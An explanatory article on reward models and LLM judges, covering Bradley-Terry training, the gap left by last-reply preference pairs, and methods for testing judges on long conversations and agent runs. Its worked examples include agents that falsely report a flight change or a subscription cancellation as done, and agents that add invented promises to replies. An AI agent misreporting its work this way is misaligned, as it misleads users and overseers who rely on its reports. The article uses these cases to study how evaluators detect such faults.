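# Reward models for multi-turn dialogue, long contexts and agent trajectories

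## Reward models and the inputs they were trained on

A reward model scores a language model's outputs, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human judgement or success at a task. Developers need one wherever no simple check exists. A program can compare a sum with the right answer or run tests on code, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences, such as which of two pieces of advice is more useful.

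Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model, called the policy, towards the answers that score well.

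The same score can also be used without further training the policy. In best-of-N, a developer samples N outputs, say 16 answers to one question, and keeps the one with the highest score. This only requires the score to rank the candidates correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, for such purposes, any score works if it ranks outputs in the same order as the true reward.

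Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score, and the reward model's mistakes do more harm here because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. The standard objective therefore maximises the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. For most reward models, those outputs are short chat replies.

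### How preference pairs train a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one task, two outputs, and a label that marks one output as chosen and the other as rejected. The label comes from a person or from another language model. To turn such choices into numbers, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It gives each output a score r and assumes that only the gap between two scores decides how likely people are to prefer one output to the other:

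`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)`, where `sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`

Training then minimises, over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss:

`loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)`

Suppose the chosen reply scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1.0 and its sigmoid is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the chosen reply. The loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the prediction would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the rejected reply, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

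Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would produce the same prediction and loss as scores of 2.0 and 1.0. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a reply is correct; getting that probability requires fitting a further conversion. A pair also doesn't record how much better the chosen reply was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, where the two choices don't show which preference is stronger. The model can only infer strength by generalising from one comparison to another.

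Developers usually build such a model by adding a linear layer to an existing language model. The layer computes a weighted sum that turns the network's internal state into one number, which developers read at the last token of the reply (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use. Training on a pair of three-hundred-step agent runs would therefore use one label and two scores, the same as training on a pair of fifty-word replies.

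### Kinds of reward model

The kind of model just described is a scalar reward model, which reads one output and returns a single number. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write a judgement, often with reasons, before giving its verdict. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), for instance, the model receives a query and exactly two replies, reasons in writing about criteria such as accuracy and level of detail, and then names the better reply. An LLM judge is a general language model that does the same job without special training, using a prompt that contains the outputs and some criteria. Lambert treats "generative reward model" and "LLM judge" as synonyms. The difference matters to builders because they can train a generative reward model to reduce its errors, but can reduce a judge's errors only by improving the prompt or using a better model.

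Pointwise reward models score one output at a time. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, calls this the most widely used pattern. Pairwise models compare two outputs and choose between them. Whether a model is pointwise or pairwise does not determine the form of its verdict or its training data. A Bradley-Terry model trains on pairs but scores outputs one at a time, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) notes. PairRM, an older model, takes two outputs and returns one number whose sign marks the winner.

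Pairwise scoring can also rank a larger group through repeated comparisons, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends it where relative quality matters more than an absolute score. The compute required grows with the size of the group and the length of the outputs. Comparing each of 16 candidates with every other takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 15, and the input for each comparison must hold two outputs. This takes little compute for chat replies but a lot for agent runs of 50,000 tokens.

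Reward models also differ in what they score. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole answer or run, while a process reward model scores each intermediate step. An agent run of thirty actions would therefore get one score from an outcome reward model and thirty from a process reward model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that process reward models are more expensive to train because they need finer labels.

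Scalar reward models have done very well on short outputs. Liu and colleagues trained models of at most 8 billion parameters using only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the best of them averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks in 2025, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better when judging correctness. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, o3-mini at its highest effort scored 86.2 and the best scalar model scored 83.4. These models are now old, and the benchmarks mostly resemble the data that the scalar models were trained on.

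### What the training pairs contain

The training data is short. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes a public collection of 81,973 preference pairs that many later reward models reused. Its prompts average 96 tokens and its replies 527. The average number of "turns" is 2.2, which evidently counts messages, since the paper's table lists 2 for datasets that match one prompt with one reply. Only one of the seven component datasets averages more than one exchange, and it supplies 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the total.

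Li and colleagues call this collection representative of standard preference data, which they say consists mostly of single-turn pairs, along with longer conversations whose two versions differ only in the last reply. They could drop every conversation longer than five turns or 2,048 tokens and still keep about 73,000 pairs. They attribute the pattern to annotation time, because comparing two long conversations that may differ subtly in several places takes an annotator much longer than comparing two replies.

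The 2025 collection from Liu and colleagues is larger but has the same form. It holds 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources, and their deduplication procedure treats each pair as a conversation history, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The history contains all earlier messages from both sides, and the two replies are always versions of the assistant's final message. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the prompts, and planning makes up 0.62%. They trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which fit most samples without truncation.

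Using several reward models to cover each other's gaps doesn't help much either. The same team examined the top 20 models on RewardBench, the first standard benchmark for reward models, and found that 16 of them shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

The last-reply format goes back at least to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the one to continue from. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The resulting reward models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange than on later ones, across which accuracy was nearly constant.

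This result means that a reward model can choose the next reply about as well at the fourth exchange as at the second. It doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a good four-exchange conversation from a bad one, because the workers only chose between two replies to the same conversation history.

### What those pairs leave untrained

A little algebra shows what is missing. Write h for the shared history, meaning everything before the last reply, and y for the last reply. Any score splits into two parts:

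`r(h, y) = f(h) + g(y given h)`

One can take f(h) to be the average score over the replies that might follow h, and g to be the amount by which this particular reply lies above or below that average. In the Bradley-Terry loss only the gap counts, and for two replies to the same history the gap is:

`[f(h) + g(chosen given h)] − [f(h) + g(rejected given h)] = g(chosen given h) − g(rejected given h)`

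The term f(h) cancels, so the loss on such pairs does not change if we add 5 to the score of every conversation that opens in French, or 50 to every conversation in which the assistant made a factual error before its last reply. The training signal therefore does not constrain how the model compares two different histories.

Rafailov and colleagues formally define two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent functions predict identical preferences and lead to the same best policy under the penalised objective described above. The second result explains why the omission does little harm in ordinary chat training. When a policy answers a given prompt, or a developer picks among 16 answers to it, f is the same for all the candidates, so its value does not affect which one is best.

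The history term f matters when the candidates have different histories. Suppose a user asks for a week's holiday for under $1,000. In conversation A, the assistant plans a $3,000 trip, the user then asks what to pack, and the last reply is an excellent packing list. In conversation B, the plan fits the budget and the packing list is just as good, so B is the better conversation. Let g be 1 for both lists. A reward model with f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 3 scores A at 1 and B at 4, which is the right order. A reward model with f(A) = 3 and f(B) = 0 reverses these scores. The two models can have the same loss on every pair that shares a history, so training on such pairs does not favor the first model.

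Scoring each reply separately and adding up the scores does not solve this problem. The sum includes f for every intermediate history, and those histories differ between A and B from the second reply onwards. Some developers have normalised scores to average zero for each prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues mention as a way to reduce variance. This is harmless when choosing the next reply. But if each conversation history were treated as a prompt, the average score after a botched history would equal the average after a good one, whereas judging conversations requires the average to be higher after the good one.

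All this concerns only the loss, however, and in a neural network the same weights compute both f and g. A network that has learned from single-turn pairs to give lower scores to plans that exceed the budget may well give conversation A a lower score too, since the over-budget plan is still in its input.

Reward modelling depends on this sort of carry-over from the start. Sun and colleagues contrast it with public chatbot leaderboards, where one study estimated the strength of 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, a reply typically appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate its score by itself, and the method works because the network predicts scores from features that many inputs share. Sun and colleagues prove that the learned gaps between scores approach the true ones, given enough data and a sufficiently smooth true reward. But the guarantee covers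 average error on pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, so it does not extend to comparisons of different histories if the training set has none.

According to the same analysis, the two outputs in a comparison do not, in theory, need to answer the same prompt. Under simple statistical assumptions, outputs for different prompts differ more in quality on average than outputs for the same prompt, so annotators should label more of the pairs correctly.

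How well a given reward model compares histories therefore has to be measured. Li and colleagues got better conversations from best-of-N, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, after adding training pairs that differ over several turns, which is one sign that training on pairs with a shared history does not fully carry over. The algebra does not apply directly to a pairwise generative reward model, because it computes no separate f that could cancel. But if both sides of every training pair shared a history, the model was not trained to compare histories. An LLM judge's ability to compare them depends on its general training.

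### Three harder inputs

The first harder input is a long document. A tenant uploads an 80-page lease and asks how much notice she must give. Page 12 requires 60 days, and an amendment on page 74 changes this to 90. One answer gives 60 days and another 90, and both are fluent. The lease belongs to the shared history, so the cancellation of f causes no problem here. The new difficulty is length. The right preference depends on one sentence among tens of thousands of tokens, and a reward model whose training prompts averaged a hundred tokens has had few examples that required finding such a sentence. Most of the lease would not fit within a limit of 16,000 tokens.

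A long conversation may contain far less text, but its parts depend on one another. A user mentions a nut allergy in her first message, and eight exchanges later the assistant suggests a walnut pesto. The recipe looks fine to a reader who sees only that reply. Li and colleagues list coherence, consistency and the use of earlier messages as qualities that depend on how turns relate, in addition to the quality of each reply. Replies also change what the user writes next, so two conversations that start from the same question soon contain different user messages. A reward model that compares them has to weigh their histories, which it does not learn to do from pairs that differ only in the last reply.

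A trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, adds further kinds of content. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, describe it as a sequence of user inputs, reasoning, tool executions and feedback from the environment. Their trajectories range from 2 to 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. An agent asked to move a flight to Friday might find a Friday seat, book it, cancel the old ticket and report that the change is done. It might instead cancel the old ticket first, get no Friday seats from the search tool, and still report that the change is done, possibly in the same words.

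A reward model has to check the policy's statements against tool output, which the policy did not write. Wang and colleagues warn that a test that looks only at the final response can miss that a fluent answer contradicts the tool output. According to their comparison, the benchmarks RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench include neither multi-turn context nor tool results. Actions also have lasting effects, so a ticket that the agent cancels stays cancelled whatever the agent writes afterwards.

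The point where the two versions in a pair diverge determines how much of this a reward model can learn. The two flight runs share only the task and the list of tools. If an annotator labels whole runs as chosen and rejected, only the f of that shared opening cancels, and the loss depends on everything from the first action on, though a single label covers all of it. If a developer instead splits the runs into single steps and compares two possible next actions after the same record, the f of that entire record cancels. Training then doesn't stop the model from scoring a run where the agent has already thrown away the ticket as highly as one where the agent still has it.

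## How to test a reward model on long inputs

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen output higher than the rejected one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure. Random scoring gives an accuracy of 50%.

To test a reward model on long inputs, a developer collects outputs from several policies, labels them, and pairs them so that length and format don't reveal which output is better. The developer then runs the reward model on the pairs, in both orders if it is a pairwise judge, and reports accuracy by length and turn count.

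### Collecting the outputs

Test outputs should come from several policies because reward models tend to favour replies from their own base model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models score replies from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given base model ranked its replies slightly higher than other reward models did. If most chosen outputs in a test came from Llama and most rejected ones from Qwen, a Llama-based reward model would gain accuracy without judging any better.

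Wang and colleagues produced 70% of the trajectories in their agent benchmark by running several models on the same tasks, and made the rest by planting faults. Three of the judges they tested (Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1) also generated trajectories, so self-preference may affect those judges' results.

Developers know what is wrong when they plant a fault, but planted faults can be too easy to spot. For their factuality questions, Malik and colleagues produced some wrong replies by telling a model to insert subtle errors and took others from models that erred unprompted. Reward models were less accurate on the unprompted errors, so it is worth reporting accuracy on natural and planted faults separately.

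### Deciding which output is better

A program can check the results of some tasks. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents, compares the final state of a database with the correct state and returns a pass or a fail. Such a check would fail the agent that cancelled the old ticket without booking a Friday seat, whatever it told the user.

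Program checks often reject valid work, though. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the official checks of five web benchmarks with the verdicts of six experts, who labelled 1,302 runs by web agents. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the checks' passes (precision), and the checks passed 55.9% of the runs that experts called successful (recall). A check might, for instance, fail an agent that found an equally valid listing to the one its rule expects. A reward model scored against these checks would be marked wrong whenever it recognised a success that they had missed.

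Unit tests for code have similar faults. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-RM* that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue the agent had to fix. Pass/fail results also can't rank two runs that both pass.

Human experts can accept a solution that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label some of the runs, and the two agreed about success in 89.3% of them. A reward model as good as the second annotator would therefore score about 89%. Agreement is lower on general preferences between replies. Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older preference test sets to 60–70%, so a score of 68% there may leave little room for improvement.

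A panel of LLM judges costs less. Wang and colleagues used three judges to score each trajectory from 1 to 5, took the median, and reviewed cases further when the scores differed widely. They discarded cases that stayed ambiguous. Malik and colleagues dropped about 30% of their factuality questions because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about them. The discarded cases are probably harder than average, which makes the remaining test easier than real use. Judges with the same weakness can also agree on a wrong label, which checking for disagreement won't catch.

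A human check of the panel's labels helps if it measures how often the panel picks the right answer. Wang and colleagues had two people independently judge 291 pairs and reported a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between the two people of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task. This shows that the pairs have a fairly clear answer, but not how often the panel picked it.

Overlap metrics, which compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, are the cheapest and least reliable source of labels. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, then combines the fraction of the answer it covers with the fraction of the reference it covers. If the reference for the lease question is "The tenant must give 90 days notice", the wrong answer "The tenant must give 60 days notice" matches six of the seven words and scores 0.86. The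 correct answer "90 days" scores 0.44, so labelling this pair by ROUGE-L would mark the wrong answer as preferred.

Real evaluations show the same problem. In an example from *RAGXplain* (2025), the question was when Red Bull came to the United States, and the reference answer was "1997". A full sentence with the right year scored about 0.22 on word overlap and about zero on BLEU, another overlap metric. The recall version of ROUGE also favours longer answers because they contain more of the reference's words, according to *All for law and law for all* (2025). *HELMET* (2024) found that ROUGE hardly distinguished between models on summaries of long documents. Long-RewardBench, a test of long-document judging from *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless ranks summaries by ROUGE-L.

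If a reference answer exists, a better option is to have a language model check whether the output agrees with it. *HELMET* compared such a metric with human judgements on one summarisation dataset and found agreement (kappa) of 0.91 on whether the summary's statements were correct and 0.76 on whether the summary covered the reference's points.

A developer can also get exact labels by taking a run known to be correct and changing one step. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built 400 labelled runs of a simulated support desk this way. The test should also include the correct originals because, as *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out, a judge that flags every run would catch every fault.

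For most agent tasks, a sensible approach is to check runs with a program and have experts review a sample of those it marks as failed, since most of the web-agent checks' errors were runs wrongly marked as failed.

### Building the pairs

A reward model can pass a badly built test by preferring longer or tidier outputs. *RM-Bench* (2024) reduces this risk by generating both replies with the same model and adding versions of each in controlled styles. Wang and colleagues grouped trajectories by length and share of tool text before pairing them. They also made near-misses by editing the assistant's words in a good run while leaving the tool calls and results unchanged.

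Any test should report how simple rules perform, such as picking the longer output or the one with more tool calls. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone could match complex methods for detecting fabricated statements. In the error-recovery pairs, chosen inputs averaged 4,545 tokens and rejected ones 4,462. In the safety pairs, the averages were 1,219 and 2,233, so a rule that always picks the shorter run might do well. A few very long runs could also cause that gap, so only applying the rule would show whether it works.

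The developer also has to decide where the two outputs diverge. If they share a history and differ only in the last reply, the history term f cancels in the test as it does in training. A reward model could then reach 100% accuracy and still give the higher reward to the conversation with the $3,000 holiday plan. Testing how well it scores whole conversations or runs requires pairs that diverge early.

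### Swapping the order and counting unreadable verdicts

Pairwise judges may favour whichever output comes first. If the chosen output always came first, a judge that always picked the first would score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore present every pair in both orders and average the results, so this judge would score 50%.

Accuracy averaged over both orders doesn't show how often a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 50 pairs out of 100, wrong in both on 10, and changes its answer on the other 40. Its averaged accuracy is 70%, but it is right in both orders on only half the pairs, so the share of reversals should be reported separately. Pointwise models don't need the order swapped, but an LLM judge that rates outputs from 1 to 10 often gives several the same rating. Malik and colleagues gave half a point when the right answer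 tied with one other.

Generative reward models and LLM judges sometimes return text from which a program can't extract a verdict. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryRewardBench*, a test with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, count these outputs as wrong. Measured accuracy is then:

`measured accuracy = share readable × accuracy on readable outputs`

If 30% of a judge's outputs are unreadable and count as wrong, and 65% of the rest are right, its accuracy is 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, although the judge does better than chance on the readable outputs. Replacing the unreadable outputs with coin tosses would raise the expected accuracy to 60.5%.

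The weakest model in *MemoryRewardBench* scored 38.2%. A judge that guessed would get this score if 24% of its outputs were unreadable and counted as wrong. So would a judge that was right on 65% of its readable outputs, if 41% were unreadable. The guessing judge is useless, but the other may only need a stricter output format or a second attempt. A report should therefore give the unreadable share and the accuracy on the rest, at each length. Otherwise, an increase in format errors on long inputs looks like worsening judgement. The readable cases may be easier than the others, however, so the 65% might not hold for the outputs a developer recovers.

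A scalar reward model always returns a number for an input that fits its context window. If its accuracy at picking the better of two outputs falls clearly below 50%, the model is probably relying on a misleading feature, such as length in a test where the worse output is usually longer.

### Reporting by length, with the sampling error

A single average can hide poor accuracy on long inputs. If a reward model gets 80% of 900 short pairs right and 45% of 100 long pairs, its overall accuracy is 76.5%. Accuracy should be broken down by turn count separately from length, because thirty short messages can take up fewer tokens than one tool result.

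Length also tends to vary with the kind of task. Among the pairs from Wang and colleagues, those about irrelevant or unavailable tools average 2.2 turns, and the hardest planning pairs average 20.9, so comparing short and long runs in that set partly compares two kinds of task. One remedy is to break results down by both task and length. Another is to add irrelevant text while keeping the question and both answers fixed. This isolates length, but Wang and colleagues object that artificially extended inputs lose the way steps in a real run depend on each other.

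Splitting the results leaves fewer pairs in each group. With n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately:

`margin = 1.96 × sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n)`

The main length experiment on Long-RewardBench has 150 cases per length interval, which gives a margin of error of 8 points either way at 50% accuracy. Wang and colleagues have 51 safety pairs, which gives a margin of 14 points, so a score of 57% on those pairs is compatible with guessing. Halving the 8-point margin takes four times as many pairs, or 600. Running each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample size, because the two verdicts concern the same pair.

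When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, looking only at the pairs where one is right and the other wrong gives a more precise comparison. If model A alone is right on 20 of 150 pairs and model B alone on 8, A leads by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points on that difference. The lead is therefore probably real, even though the two models' separate margins may overlap.

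### AUC and calibration error

Pairwise accuracy compares outputs for the same task. Some uses also require scores to be comparable across tasks, for example when a developer keeps every run that scores above 0.8. AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2. The success scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

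Now suppose the runs scored 0.9 and 0.5 belong to one task and the runs scored 0.4 and 0.2 to another. The successful run scores higher in each task, so pairwise accuracy is 100%, while AUC is still 0.75. The reward model can pick the better run for each task, but no single threshold separates successes from failures. Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over all their runs together, 32 for each of 500 coding tasks, so their figure includes comparisons between tasks.

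The expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether a score can serve as a probability, which AUC can't do because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the model produces raw Bradley-Terry scores, the developer first converts them into probabilities. The developer then groups trajectories with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 trajectories score 0.9 and 60 succeed, the gap is 0.3. If another 100 score 0.2 and 20 succeed, their gap is zero, and the ECE over all 200 is 0.15.

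A low ECE alone doesn't show that a reward model is good. If half of all runs succeed, a model that scores every run 0.5 has an ECE of zero but an AUC of only 0.5, because it gives successful and failed runs the same score. Conversely, halving every score leaves AUC unchanged but can make calibration much worse.

### Choosing a measure, and the limits of general benchmarks

| Use of the reward model | What it has to get right | Measure |
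|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two outputs | The order within each pair | Pairwise accuracy |
| Best-of-N | The top output for each task | Success rate of the outputs it keeps |
| Filtering runs for training data | Few failures among the runs it accepts | Precision, reported with recall |
| Reinforcement learning | The order of good and bad runs, and the size of the scores | AUC and ECE, then a trial training run |

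Best-of-N needs its own test because a single failure with an inflated score can be selected over every success, and a larger N makes such a failure more likely. For filtering, Lù and colleagues favour precision because every failure that the judge accepts becomes a training example for the next model. Recall matters less for filtering, as long as enough successes remain.

A reward model's performance is hardest to predict when it is used for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues found that two reward models with almost equal best-of-N gains led to very different training results, and they attributed the difference to AUC and calibration. If the training method compares only runs of the same task, AUC calculated within each task is more relevant than AUC calculated across all tasks.

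General benchmarks predict best-of-N results fairly well, at least on short tasks. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most domains the reward model must pick the one right reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the average best-of-16 score on seven standard tests.

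Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained a policy from the Tulu family that averaged 54.1 on their tests before training. A reward model built on Llama scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 but raised the policy's average only to 54.5. One built on the same Tulu model as the policy scored 55.6 on the benchmark and raised the average to 60.7. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with them.

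Neither benchmark covers the inputs discussed here. The original RewardBench tests chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and its only multi-turn data is a set of Anthropic conversations in a supplementary section that counts for half as much as the others. RewardBench 2 has no multi-turn context or tool results, and it compares replies only with others to the same prompt, so it can't test comparisons between histories. A high score on RewardBench 2 is evidence that a reward model judges short replies well, and a developer who extends the model to longer inputs can use the benchmark to check that it still does.

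## What to show the reward model: the full record, a summary or only the ending

A developer must choose which parts of an agent run to show the reward model. The full record contains the most evidence, but it can take up tens of thousands of tokens and may not fit in the context window. The developer can instead cut part of the record, replace older parts with a running summary (often called a memory), turn each step into a short log entry, or keep only the user's request and the agent's final reply.

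A shorter input takes less compute to score but can leave out the evidence of a fault. In the flight example, a reward model given only the reply may be unable to distinguish the two runs, in which case training on its scores would not steer the policy toward the better one.

### Only the request and the reply

Mohammadi measured this effect on the simulated support desk. In a correct run, the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. Of the 400 runs, 100 are correct and 300 each contain one planted fault, 50 for each of six fault types. Four types leave the reply unchanged: looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, requesting the policy for an invented product, refunding without the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stops early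 or adds an invented promise to its reply.

Mohammadi made each faulty run by editing a correct one. In four types of fault, the edit leaves the reply unchanged, so an LLM judge shown only the request and the reply gets the same input for the faulty run as for the correct one. A judge with 14 billion parameters flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in each of these types, but it flagged the correct version of each of those runs too, so it had not detected any of the faults.

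The share of faults the judge appeared to catch differed between fault types because the faults occurred in different kinds of runs. The judge flagged 23 of 34 correct refunds but only 10 of 66 correct escalations. Missing eligibility checks and wrong amounts occur only in refund runs, so the judge appeared to catch about three quarters of them. It appeared to catch a third of the other two types, which occur in all kinds of cases.

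Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with its own correct original:

`paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged`

The score is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their originals it flags, so a judge that flags 90% of the faulty runs and 30% of the originals scores 0.6. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags both equally often scores 0, as the reply-only judge did on all four types. Subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate across all correct runs would have been misleading. The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the runs with wrong refund amounts and 33 of the 100 correct runs, so it would have scored 0.43 on that type even though it also flagged 76% of those runs' originals.

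The reply was more useful when the fault changed it. The same judge flagged every run that stopped early, with a paired discrimination of 0.66.

### The full record, and what to ask about it

The same 14B model, when shown every step and prompted to check each one, flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the flagged runs would contain a fault.

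This judge had both a fuller input and a different instruction, so Mohammadi varied the two separately. On the faults that left the reply unchanged, paired discrimination was:

| Judge's input | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge needed to see the agent's steps, but its instructions also mattered. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

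The step-checking judge was poor at checking the reply itself. It caught 9 of 50 invented promises, and 8 of those used the same sentence about a voucher. In one run it missed, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, though no tool result mentioned cancelling it. The judge went through all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A separate question asking whether the tool results support each claim in the reply might help, though Mohammadi did not test one.

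The testbed is very simple. A script produced the correct runs, each planted fault was a single edit, and the step-checking judge's prompt averaged only about 1,000 tokens. The judge's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on runs of 50,000 tokens.

It also didn't carry over to runs where a language model controlled the agent. A rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 such runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs and 4 of the other 47, while the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the judges, and the checker can't detect every type of fault.

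Reading every step took 10.4 seconds per run, compared with 3.5 seconds for reading only the reply. Judges can also read much longer records. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that operate a computer, sometimes over hundreds of steps. After trying many designs, its developers chose an LLM judge that reads the whole run in one request.

### Sampling or truncating the record

Agents that operate phones produce a screenshot at every step, so developers often show the judge only some of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Four models judged 80.5% to 85.5% of the runs correctly from the final screenshot alone, which took about 1,000 tokens. Showing them 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. This larger input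 took 3,500 tokens with GPT-5-mini.

The final screen was therefore enough to judge most of these tasks, but it can mislead when an agent completes the task and then moves to another screen. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined 48 runs that at least four of five judging methods, run with GPT-5-mini, got wrong. In 12 of them, the judges relied too much on the final screen and missed evidence of success earlier in the run.

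Adding screenshots helps only while they are still legible. When the total number of pixels was fixed, GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 smaller ones and 86.7% with 192 tiny ones.

When a text record exceeds the context window, the developer has to cut part of it. Cutting the start can remove the user's request or a constraint such as the nut allergy, and cutting the end removes the reply and often the evidence of whether the task succeeded. Cutting the middle keeps both ends but loses tool results that the reply may contradict. A scalar reward model's score won't show that evidence was missing. The developer should choose the cut deliberately, count the inputs it affects and report accuracy on them separately.

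### Logs and running summaries

A log keeps an entry for every step but makes each one much shorter. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) builds its logs from screenshots. For each step, a model receives the action and the screens before and after it, with the click position marked and a close-up of the result. The model then writes down what changed. This can show that a click on "Save" did nothing, even though the agent continued as if the file had been saved. A judge reads the logs of all candidate runs, along with each run's first and last screenshots, and picks one run.

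With ten runs per task, this raised GPT-5's success rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, from 62.6% to 69.9%. The logs also made it possible to compare so many runs at once. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried a version that used only screenshots, but the context window limited it to 50 screenshots, or five per run.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the logs. With GPT-5 Mini, the method reached 60.2%, compared with 50.4% for an adapted version of another judge and 49.8% for a single run. But the other judge scored each run separately, so the two methods differed in more than their input.

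A summary given to a judge should describe what the agent did and leave the judge to decide whether it was correct. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) condenses coding runs into four fields: the goal, the context explored, the edits made and an overview of the path taken. The summarizer is instructed to describe observable actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct. The paper uses these summaries to predict benchmark scores, but the same rule makes sense for a judge's input. If a summary says "fixed the bug" when the agent only edited a file, the judge may repeat the mistake.

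A running summary is riskier because a model rewrites it after each new chunk of text, and any fact the model drops may be lost for good. In MemoryRewardBench, Tang and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise such failures. Most of the benchmark's 2,400 pairs contain two records of how a summary changed as a model worked through a document or conversation. In the rest, a model writes a long text in stages, and its earlier output serves as the memory. In outcome-based pairs, only one record leads to a correct result. In process-based pairs, both results are correct, but one record is more accurate, concise or coherent.

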